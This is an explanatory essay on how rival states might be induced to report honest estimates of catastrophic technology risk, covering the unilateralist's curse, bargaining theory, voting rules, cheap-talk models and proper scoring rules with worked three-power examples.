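# Getting honest risk estimates from rival powers

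## Why rival powers may misstate the risks of a shared decision

Some technologies could harm the whole world even if only one country released them. Countries that want to decide together about such a technology need an estimate of its risk, and their own governments and laboratories hold much of the evidence. Each country also stands to gain or lose from the decision, so each has a reason to distort what it tells the others. Economists study such problems as mechanism design, statisticians and computer scientists as belief elicitation, and political scientists as part of the theory of bargaining between states. A "power" here means a state, bloc or comparable actor that answers to no higher authority and can act alone. A power's estimate is the probability it privately believes, and its report is the figure it gives the others.

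### When the most optimistic estimate decides

Rival powers may also misstate risks through honest error. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty nations, any of which could cool the earth by emitting sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone. Even if all twenty have the common good in mind, the project goes ahead on the judgment of the nation that views it most favorably, and that judgment is the one most likely to be too favorable.

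In their model, a project has a true value V, which may be negative. Each of N agents sees V plus an independent random error and acts if the sum is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, the chance that at least one agent launches a harmful project is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose V = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty. The same arithmetic applies when any one agent can block a good project, because the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate.

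Agents who understand this can correct for it. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Majority voting and sharing all information also work well in their simulations. But all of these remedies are designed for agents who want the best result for everyone and differ only in what they have seen.

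Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, doubts that the curse matters much in ordinary international affairs, because long negotiations make governments share information and compare their estimates of the benefits. He makes an exception for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, where experience gives little guidance. Negotiation can help in this way, but pooling estimates removes the curse only if governments report them honestly, and a government that wants a particular result can report an estimate that favors it.

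### Three powers and a bar

Suppose three powers must decide whether to allow a technology that might cause a global catastrophe. Power A leads in developing it, wants to release it and believes the risk is 2 percent. Power B lags, wants a ban and believes the risk is 4 percent. Power C is undecided and believes the risk is 3 percent. They have agreed to forbid the release if their combined estimate exceeds 5 percent, and for now they combine their reports by taking the plain average.

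| Reports | A | B | C | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3.0% | Allow |
| B exaggerates | 2% | 11% | 3% | 5.3% | Forbid |
| A understates in reply | 0% | 11% | 3% | 4.7% | Allow |
| B exaggerates further | 0% | 13% | 3% | 5.3% | Forbid |

Honest reports would allow the release, so B gains from overstating the risk. A has no need to lie until it expects B to do so. If all three beliefs had been twice as high, the honest average would have been 6 percent, and A would have been the first to gain from lying, because it could lower the average to 4.7 percent by reporting zero. Either way, C can soon learn very little from the figures about what A and B believe.

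The powers can also cheat by misreporting benefits. If a release brings a benefit G when it goes well and a loss H when it goes badly, it is worthwhile only if the risk is below a bar of G/(G + H). A bar of 5 percent corresponds to a loss nineteen times as large as the benefit. If A persuades the others that the benefit is twice its true size, the bar rises to about 9.5 percent. If B persuades them that it is half its true size, the bar falls to about 2.6 percent, and the powers can forbid a worthwhile release even when all their risk estimates are honest.

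A has reason to play down a danger that threatens it too, because it bears only part of the harm and collects most of the prize. A race can weaken its caution further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest for artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything and both sides share the catastrophic risk. In that model, the size of the risk does not affect whether a player deploys or delays.

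The leader is not always the one that wants release. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each pause or race toward superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability. A leader can often pause because it will probably win anyway, while a laggard's best hope is to cut corners. Their formulas can be applied to a winner-takes-all race with moderate technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2 in their notation), a 15 percent chance that a racing winner loses control, and a leader that would win an even contest 80 percent of the time. The leader then does best to pause, whatever its rival does, once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 0.27 times the value of a safe win. The laggard does best to race until that harm exceeds about 1.8 times the value. Between these two thresholds, the leader would exaggerate the risk and the laggard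 would play it down. So a power's position in the race does not by itself show whether it will overstate or understate the risk. Roussel and colleagues also treat the harm from a catastrophe as fixed and objective, and leave differing beliefs about it to later work.

### Lies, honest errors and different values

Suppose B reports a risk of 8 percent. It may believe the risk is 4 percent but exaggerate because it wants a ban. It may sincerely believe 8 percent because its analysts relied on a poor model. Or it may believe 4 percent but double the number because it considers a catastrophe twice as bad as the others do. C sees the same report in all three cases but would want to respond differently to each. More evidence and more opinions can help correct an honest error. To discourage lying, C needs some way to make honest reporting serve B's interests. Neither remedy resolves a difference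 in values, since two powers can agree exactly on the probability and still want opposite decisions.

Real disputes mix conflicting interests with differences in judgment. Bostrom and colleagues point to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which presumably reflect national interests and others different estimates of what would serve the common good. When the United States vetoed a draft resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a government making such an argument believes the forecast or is using it to justify a preference.

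Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, treat an expert's belief and the expert's outside interest as separate quantities. In their example, a city asks climate scientists how likely an extreme storm is before it decides how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk, and one who owns property that the barriers would devalue may understate it. A scientist's stake in the decision is what they gain from one choice over another, apart from any reward for accuracy. The three powers have much larger stakes of the same kind.

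### Why states misrepresent what they know

Private information is whatever one participant knows and the others cannot readily check. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why states do not simply share it. War is costly, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If two states can either divide $100 or fight for all of it at even odds and a cost of $20 each, fighting is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than war. But if each side feels certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. The states could correct this overconfidence and find a bargain by comparing what they know, so Fearon asks why they don't.

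Fearon argues that each side wants to avoid war but also wants a good deal. A state may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight to win concessions. It may hide its strength to protect a surprise attack, or hide its intentions so as not to look like the aggressor. He then considers a state that can announce which interests it would fight for, with no penalty for a false announcement. If a tough announcement made the rival demand less, every state would make it, weak or strong, and the rival would learn nothing from it. He proves that, as long as the rival does not choose its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever the state announces, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without an announcement.

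The crisis of July 1914 fits this reasoning. On 18 July, Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning did little to change minds in Berlin. It was true, but Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

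Concealment was the larger problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved, but it had no good way to share this with Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe a claim without evidence, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

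A power assessing a dangerous technology can report a false risk figure as easily as an honest one. If reporting an 11 percent risk will get it the ban it wants, it will do so even if it believes the risk is 4 percent. The evidence behind an honest figure may also be too sensitive to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of joint research on AI threats to a country's digital infrastructure, which may require that country to describe the infrastructure to a rival. Disclosure can also intensify competition. In the technology races modeled by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that learn they are close may race harder.

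The parallel with war has limits. Fearon writes about military strength and resolve, where one side's advantage is largely the other's loss, whereas a global catastrophe would hurt every power. Their shared interest in avoiding it should make the powers somewhat more candid, though the three-power example suggests it will not make them honest. Fearon also acknowledges that states can make their words believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing troops, or by building a reputation over many similar dealings. Reputation probably helps less with a one-time, irreversible decision.

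### Mechanisms and honest equilibria

If asking is not enough, the powers can try to change the consequences of an answer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, credits the central idea to Leonid Hurwicz. A mechanism is a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The plain average with its 5 percent bar is a mechanism, and other mechanisms also attach payments to the reports. An equilibrium is a set of messages, one from each participant, in which no participant could do better by changing only its own message.

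*Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) uses a piano sale to show how a reasonable rule can reward dishonesty. Erika, the seller, and Peter, the buyer, each name a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade at the midpoint. If both were honest, every worthwhile sale would happen. But if Erika names slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price in all the rest. Peter understates his value for the same reason. If their valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both follow simple linear bidding strategies, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika, so they miss worthwhile sales where the difference is smaller.

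A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting honestly. In the strongest version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. In a weaker version, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, honesty need only be best on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest too. The difference matters among rivals because, under the weaker version, each power must count on its rivals' honesty before offering its own.

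The revelation principle holds that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can be reproduced by an incentive-compatible one in which participants report their private information directly. To see why, suppose a participant with private information t does best to send the message m(t) in the original mechanism. A new mechanism can take a report of t, compute m(t) and apply the original rule. Falsely reporting t′ then has the same effect as sending m(t′) did before, and the participant already preferred m(t). Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the outcome is unchanged.

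The principle is most useful for showing that a goal can't be reached. If no honest, direct mechanism can reach it, no scheme of offers, threats and conferences can either. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) uses the principle this way because nobody can say in advance who will make proposals in a crisis or in what order.

The principle has two weaknesses. A mechanism with an honest equilibrium may also have dishonest ones, and the principle does not determine which one the participants will play. It also assumes that participants can share everything relevant, including their data, their guesses about other people's data and their own interests. Wüthrich and colleagues consider that unrealistic, so their experts report only a probability.

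### What most elicitation methods assume

Most methods for getting honest probabilities need an outcome that someone can observe later, a payment participants value, and an enforcer who can carry out the decision and collect what participants owe. The city in the flood example has all three. It can wait to see whether the storm comes, has a budget for paying accurate experts, and makes the final decision about the barriers itself.

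If rival powers ban a technology, they may never find out how dangerous it was. A state that hopes for a decisive advantage over its rivals will not give it up for a modest reward. And no court or government has the authority to hold the powers to a shared decision. Fey and Ramsay note that in the standard theory, participants cannot back out of a contract they have agreed to, but a sovereign state can reject a settlement at any stage, which is one reason some disputes have no mechanism that guarantees peace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, but concedes that enforcement would be difficult after an existential disaster.

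Peer prediction, which rewards a report by comparing it with other reports, requires payments but not an observed outcome. Votes and averages require neither, though the powers must still be willing to abide by the result.

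## What voting and averaging rules can do without payments

Choosing a rule that gives a false report less effect can limit the damage it does. Suppose the three powers keep their 5 percent bar but take the median, the middle of their three reports, instead of the average.

| Reports | A | B | C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| B exaggerates | 2% | 16% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
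| C believes 6%, all honest | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| C believes 6%, B exaggerates | 2% | 16% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

With the original beliefs, B can still get its ban by exaggerating under the average, but the median stays at 3 percent however high a risk B reports. The median no longer prevents this if C believes the risk is 6 percent. B's honest report of 4 percent is then the middle one. If B instead reports more than 6 percent, C's report becomes the middle one, the median rises to 6 percent, and the powers forbid the release.

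The average is especially easy to push upward when the honest figures are small. A can lower its report by only two points, from 2 percent to zero, while B can raise its own by 96, from 4 percent to 100. In any group of fewer than twenty powers, a single report of 100 percent lifts the average above a 5 percent threshold, so any power that wants a ban can force one alone.

The median does not depend on how far the outer reports lie from the middle, so it limits the effect of sincere alarm as well as exaggeration. If B had watched a test go badly wrong and honestly put the risk at 60 percent, the median would still be 3 percent.

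### Why the median rewards honest votes but not honest estimates

The median of three reports is above 5 percent exactly when at least two of the reports are, so taking the median gives the same decision as a majority vote on whether the risk exceeds that bar. B wants a ban, so it can never lose by reporting a figure above 5 percent, whatever it believes. A can never lose by reporting a figure below 5 percent. If both report this way, C decides the outcome. Two of the three powers will support the result, but A's and B's figures will contain no information about the risk.

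The classic results in favor of the median concern reports of preferences rather than risk estimates. Suppose the powers are choosing how many years to delay the release, and A wants one year, C wants three and B wants ten. Their preferences are single-peaked if each power has a favorite delay and likes other delays less the further they are from it in either direction. The median is three years. B cannot raise it by asking for more than ten, and asking for less than three would lower it. Similarly, A cannot lower it by asking for less than one, and asking for more than three would raise it. C already gets its favorite. Honesty is a dominant strategy for all three. Under the average, B could get exactly ten years by asking for 26 if the others report honestly.

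A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can do better by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median has this property and that it beats any other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask voters only for their favorite option, treat all voters alike, and never pick an outcome when everyone prefers another. He showed that every strategy-proof rule of this kind adds some fixed ballots to the real ones, always fewer than the number of voters, and takes the median of them all.

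Three powers could therefore add two fixed ballots. If they place one at zero and one at the longest possible delay, the result is the ordinary median of the three powers' ballots. If they place both at the longest possible delay, the result is the longest delay that any power votes for. If they place both at five years, the delay is five years unless all three powers want a shorter one or all three want a longer one. The powers can build caution into the rule this way without giving any of them a reason to misstate the delay it wants.

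Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes, and voters may rank those outcomes in any order, then the rule is strategy-proof (no voter can gain by misreporting its preferences) only if one voter always gets its favorite. For example, if seven powers each vote for one option, and three choose immediate release, three a phased release and one a ban, the power that wants a ban can break the tie by voting instead for phased release, its second choice. The theorem does not apply when there are only two outcomes, and a majority vote between allowing and forbidding a release is strategy-proof.

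Single-peaked preferences are plausible for a delay, but less so for some other choices. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* contrasts a school, which people want nearby, with a prison, which they want far away. Preferences about the prison have a low point instead of a peak. Similarly, a leading power might accept either free release or a ban that binds everyone, but most dislike a partial restriction that lets its rivals catch up. Taking the median would then no longer guarantee honesty.

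Under the voting rules in Moulin's result, a power cannot gain by misstating the decision it wants. The same would hold for risk estimates only if B wanted the collective estimate to be as close as possible to its own 4 percent, but B would much prefer 6 percent. The powers could vote on the length of the delay instead of giving estimates, but C could not tell from B's vote for ten years how dangerous B thinks the technology is.

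### When each power would learn from the others

The voters in Moulin's model also know what they want, and nothing another voter knows would change their minds. But powers judging a new technology could change their minds if they learned what the others know. C, for example, may want a short delay only because it has not seen A's test results. A careful voter in C's position considers what the others must know for its own vote to change the outcome.

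Suppose the three powers want the same thing and each runs one secret test. The test raises an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 20 percent of safe ones. Everyone initially believes this technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and they want to release it only if that chance is below 5 percent. If C's test raises an alarm, the chance of danger on that evidence alone is about 31 percent, and C should vote for a ban.

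Requiring unanimity for release can lead a power to suppress a warning, even though the rule looks cautious. Suppose C's test raises an alarm, and C assumes that A and B vote according to their tests. C's vote matters only if A and B both vote for release, which means that both of their tests were reassuring. Two reassuring results and one alarm put the chance of danger at about 2.7 percent, so C should ignore its own test and vote for release. Under majority rule, C's vote matters only when A and B disagree. Their results then cancel out, so C does best to follow its own test.

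*Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) finds that this reasoning can be even more damaging when votes are only advisory. In the model, many senders each receive a noisy signal and vote for or against a proposal, then a receiver sees the tally and decides. Earlier work assumed that the senders and the receiver would agree if they knew the facts, and differed only in how much doubt they would tolerate. Large groups could then inform the receiver almost perfectly, as long as that difference was not too great. Chen adds a middling state of the world in which the receiver wants the proposal and the senders do not. In a large group whose votes carry information, a sender can infer that its vote will change the outcome only if the state is middling or bad, so it votes against the proposal whatever its own signal. When the difference in tolerance for doubt is moderate, even a tiny chance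 of the middling state makes the votes worthless once the group is large enough.

Three powers are not a large group, so the collapse may not be complete. Chen also finds that a receiver that can commit in advance can remedy the problem by choosing at random between two majority thresholds, but sovereign powers would have trouble committing to such a lottery.

### What an interested power can credibly say

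C holds the deciding vote in the three-power example, so it would help if A and B could tell C something useful before the vote. A and B can say anything without penalty, C cannot check what they say, and C remains free to vote as it likes. Economists call such communication cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model.

In its simplest version, the true state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A sender observes θ and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action a. The receiver wants a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)². The sender wants a to equal θ + b and loses (a − θ − b)². Both sides know b, the sender's bias. In the example, the scale from 0 to 1 stands for a risk between 0 and 10 percent, and the action is how strictly C restricts the technology. If B is the sender and b is 0.05, B wants restrictions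 suited to a risk half a percentage point higher than the true one.

Exact honesty cannot last, because if C believed B's figures, B would add half a point to each. C would learn to subtract the half point, and B would then add more. There is always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which B's messages are unrelated to what it knows and C ignores them. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium divides the scale into bands, and the sender reveals only which band contains the truth.

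Suppose C responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the band that B names. For B to name the right band, it must be indifferent between the two neighboring midpoints whenever the truth lies exactly on a boundary. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on cheap talk, works out what this requires. If x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the boundaries, then

xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + 4b,

so each band is wider than the one below it by 4b. The widths of N bands must add up to 1, which makes the lowest band 1/N − 2(N − 1)b wide. That width must be greater than zero, so N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

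With a bias of 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so B can send at most three. The three messages mean that the risk is below about 1.3 percent, between 1.3 and 4.7 percent, or above 4.7 percent. With a bias of 0.25, the left-hand side is exactly 1 for two messages, so B can tell C nothing.

The highest band covers more than half the scale and the lowest about an eighth of it, so C learns most when B's information goes against B's own interest. The three messages remove about four-fifths of C's expected squared error. They reduce B's expected loss by the same amount, because in this model B's expected loss is always C's plus b². B would be better off if it could commit to being honest, but C has no reason to believe such a promise. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof and shows that the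 theorem still holds.

The model lets C adjust its restrictions by degrees, but a choice between allowing and forbidding leaves less room for compromise. Suppose C thinks the risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8 percent, and will vote for a ban if its estimate exceeds 5 percent. If B favors a ban whenever the risk is above 3 percent, a warning from B raises C's estimate to 5.5 percent, and C votes for the ban. If B favors a ban whenever the risk is above 1 percent, the same warning raises C's estimate only to 4.5 percent, and C still votes against the ban. C learns nothing from a warning by a power that wants a ban at any level of risk, just as tough announcements convey nothing in Fearon's model. C would give B's warnings more weight if a shared danger brought B's threshold closer to C's, or if the powers linked this vote to many others, so that B could not claim the risk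 was high in all of them.

### Advisers with opposing interests

C can also listen to A and B together. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two experts who both know θ exactly and speak in turn, each hearing what the other says. If both are biased in the same direction, the receiver does best to consult only the less biased one. In an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, consulting the less biased expert alone gives an expected squared error of 0.0083. If neither expert knew about the other, combining their advice would reduce the error slightly, to 0.0081. But when each knows that the other is speaking, the best equilibrium in which both influence the decision has an error of 0.0247. The more biased expert's vague advice makes the other's vaguer too.

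Experts who lean in opposite directions can do much better. Suppose A, which wants looser restrictions, reports first, and B, which wants tighter ones and has a bias of 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points, reports second. C follows A's figure unless B objects by reporting a figure at least five points higher, in which case C follows B's. If the true risk is 3 percent and A reports 3, B could object and get 8. B's ideal is 5.5, which is equally far from both figures, so it has no reason to object. If A had reported 2 percent, B could have objected and got 7, which is much closer to its ideal. A would then face far stricter restrictions than if it had reported the true risk, so it reports truthfully.

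This arrangement reveals every risk below 5 percent exactly, although B alone could tell C nothing. It fails above 5 percent because a figure five points higher would exceed the top of the scale.

Krishna and Morgan call an expert an extremist if its bias is at least half the scale. Their arrangement works even if A is an extremist, as long as B is not and speaks last. If both are extremists, C learns nothing from either, at least in equilibria where a higher risk never leads to looser restrictions. Two rival powers are both extremists in this sense if, at almost any plausible risk, one wants release and the other wants a ban.

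These results also require both experts to know exactly the same thing. If they report simultaneously, C might try to deter lying by responding to any disagreement with a policy both dislike. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tests such schemes by giving each expert a small chance of observing the wrong state. When both biases are large and there is only one question to settle, no equilibrium in which the experts reveal everything survives, however small the chance of error. In the three-power example, A and B honestly disagree, so C cannot treat a disagreement as proof that someone has lied.

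Battaglini shows that a second question can solve the problem. In the 1977 US House debate on the Clean Air Act, for example, environmental groups supplied evidence about health and the car industry about jobs. In his model, the receiver believes each expert only on the matter where that expert's interests match the receiver's. With two questions and two experts whose biases do not lie along the same line, the receiver can learn everything, however strong the biases, and the result still holds when there are small errors. Suppose A has a stake only in how long the delay lasts, and B only in how the powers later share the benefits. C could ask A about the facts that bear on sharing and B about the facts that bear on the delay.

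In the original example, though, A and B want opposite outcomes on a single choice, whether to allow or forbid. Asking separately about the probability and the severity of a catastrophe would not help, because both answers affect that choice.

Limits on the possible answers can also make it impossible to keep advisers honest. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, describe a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favors education and the other favors the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker would take the military figure from the adviser who favors education, and the education figure from the adviser who favors the military. But the two figures may add up to more than the whole budget. If the biases are large enough and point in sufficiently different directions, no response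 to such reports keeps both advisers honest. Risk estimates have limits too, since a probability must lie between zero and one. Under fairly mild conditions, the policymaker can still learn something from the advisers, however large their biases, unless they want exactly opposite things.

Rival powers are also likely to hold different pieces of the evidence, whereas the experts in these models all see the whole truth. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl give each sender a distinct piece of the information and find that cheap talk then conveys nothing to a single receiver but can convey everything to several. A joint vote that depends on C looks more like the case with one receiver, while powers that share information and then each set their own policy look more like the case with several.

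In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson ran laboratory experiments in which several senders gave advice on more than one question, a setting where theory allows full disclosure. Participants achieved full disclosure in some versions of the game, but they usually communicated only part of the information. Senders tended to exaggerate, and receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret the advice.

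## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

A and B can exaggerate as long as nothing happens to them when they turn out to be wrong. A scoring rule adds a consequence by using a formula, fixed in advance, to turn a reported probability and the eventual outcome into a payment or a penalty. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to grade US Weather Bureau forecasts without tempting forecasters into "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they expected.

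Suppose the three powers forecast whether a serious accident will happen at a test site within a year. All of them will see whether it does, none can influence it, and none has a stake in any decision that depends on the forecast. Paying each power in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome would still encourage false reports. Under this rule, a power that reports a probability q of an accident receives q if there is one and 1 − q if there isn't. If it believes the probability is p, it expects to receive pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rises as q falls whenever p is below one half. A, B and C believe the risk is 2, 4 and 3 percent respectively, so all three would report zero.

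Brier penalized the square of the error instead. Let x be 1 if the accident happens and 0 if it does not, and let the penalty be (q − x)². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on what the power believes, so its report affects only (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. A rule is proper if no report does better than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If a perfect forecast earns β and the powers deduct β times the penalty, a false report costs β(q − p)² on average. (Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

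Brier's rule rewards knowledge as well as honesty. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where zero is perfect. The actual forecasts, which partly separated the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored 0.19.

### Penalties for understating a small risk

When risks are small, the Brier score penalizes understatement very lightly. A power that believes the risk is 1 percent and reports 0.1 percent loses an expected 0.000081. If β is a billion dollars, that is $81,000, and even a report of zero costs only $100,000. Overstatement can lose a power far more, because a report can be much further above a small probability than below it. A loses an expected 0.0004 by reporting zero instead of 2 percent, while B loses 0.0081 by reporting 13 percent instead of 4.

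The logarithmic score pays ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is true only when q = p. A false report costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| Report, when the belief is 1% | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
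| 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.0362 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000100 | 0.0822 |
| 0 | 0.000100 | unlimited |

The two columns are in different units. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant leaves it proper, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, so we can compare the rules more fairly by scaling up the Brier score until both penalize tiny errors equally. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) does this for an event with a probability of 0.1 percent. For a belief of 1 percent, the scaled Brier loss from reporting 0.1 percent is about 0.0041, still less than a third of the logarithmic loss. The scaled Brier loss never exceeds 0.0051 for any understatement of that belief.

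The Brier loss depends on the absolute gap between belief and report, whereas the logarithmic loss depends on their ratio. *The problem with the Brier score* criticizes the Brier score for encouraging forecasts of very small or zero probabilities. If the true risk is 1 percent, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above one of 2.5 percent, while the logarithmic score does the reverse. But the logarithmic score is also biased. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that when two forecasts miss by the same amount, the logarithmic score ranks the one closer to even odds higher.

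This changes how much each power loses by lying. Under the Brier score, reporting 13 percent adds about 22 times as much to B's expected penalty as reporting 0.1 percent adds to A's. Under the logarithmic score, the two increases are nearly the same, 0.047 for B and 0.041 for A. If C worries mainly about a complacent leader, it should prefer the logarithmic score. But no power could bear an unlimited penalty, so the logarithmic score needs a lowest permitted report to be workable. A floor of 0.1 percent would cap the penalty at about 6.9 units, but a power that sincerely believed the risk was one in a million could not report that.

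### One curve behind every proper rule

Infinitely many rules are proper, and one construction yields all of them apart from some pathological cases. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general characterization in 1956, for events with finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove a rigorous version of the form that Leonard Savage published in 1971. For an event that either happens or doesn't, choose any convex function G, meaning one whose graph never bends downward. Then pay a report of q

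- G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens, and
- G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not.

A power that believes p and reports q expects G(q) + G′(q)(p − q), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the power can expect at most G(p), which it gets by reporting p. Conversely, every proper rule gives a convex curve. Under such a rule, the expected payment from any fixed report is a straight line in the power's belief, and honest reporting always earns the highest expected payment. An honest power's expected payment therefore follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is convex.

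The gap between the curve and the line is the expected score a forecaster loses by making a false report. Gneiting and Raftery call this gap a divergence. Under a strictly proper rule, it is zero when the report matches the forecaster's belief and positive otherwise. The curve G(p) = −p(1 − p) produces the Brier score, with a gap of (q − p)². The curve p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) produces the logarithmic score, and its gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

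The powers can therefore choose which false reports to penalize most. A false report lowers a power's expected score more if the curve bends sharply between the power's belief and its report. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, and the logarithmic curve bends most near zero and one. Powers with a 5 percent threshold could instead concentrate the bend at 5 percent. In the extreme case, only a report above the threshold commits a power to a bet, which wins 19 units if the accident happens and loses 1 if it does not. The bet is worth taking exactly when the power believes the risk is above 5 percent. But reports of 6 percent and 60 percent then earn the same score, so the other powers learn only whether the power believes the risk is above 5 percent.

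### What risk aversion does to reports

All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, November 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success and is paid 100 times one minus the Brier penalty. An honest report brings 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 50 percent brings 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

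In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove that under the usual proper rules for a yes-or-no event, risk-averse forecasters shade their reports toward 50 percent, and that greater risk aversion means more shading. Such forecasters therefore overstate small risks. The paper also shows that for a logarithmic payment of size b and a forecaster whose risk aversion, α, does not change with wealth, the reported odds equal the believed odds raised to the power 1/(1 + αb).

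Suppose αb is 0.25 for all three powers. Each would then give up about 12 percent of b to avoid a fair coin toss for winning or losing b, which is fairly mild caution. Yet A would report 4.3 percent instead of 2, B would report 7.3 instead of 4, and C would report 5.8 instead of 3. Their average would rise from 3 percent to 5.8, and they would forbid the release even though none of them believes the risk exceeds the bar or wants to deceive. Smaller payments would reduce the distortion in this case, but they would also reduce the reward for honesty. A large state may not mind risking a sum that is small relative to its budget, but the officials and scientists who prepare its estimate may mind a great deal if their pay or careers depend on the score.

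If the powers know exactly how risk-averse a forecaster is, they can adjust the payments to cancel the effect. Liu and Saona characterize every rule that does this for a forecaster with constant risk aversion θ. They replace each payment s with e^(−θs) and apply Savage's construction with a concave curve instead of a convex one. Even a correct adjustment for attitudes to money may not be enough, because some people also give unlikely events more or less weight than their probability warrants. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* finds that an adjusted rule recovers those weights instead of the underlying beliefs.

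Liu and Saona also ask which rules would work for every degree of risk aversion at once. Apart from some freedom in how to treat reports of complete certainty, there are only two kinds. Under the first, the payment does not depend on the report. The second pays a fixed higher sum if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and a fixed lower sum if it does not. This second kind cannot distinguish a believed risk of 2 percent from one of 40 percent, so it cannot show whether the forecaster believes the risk is above or below a 5 percent bar.

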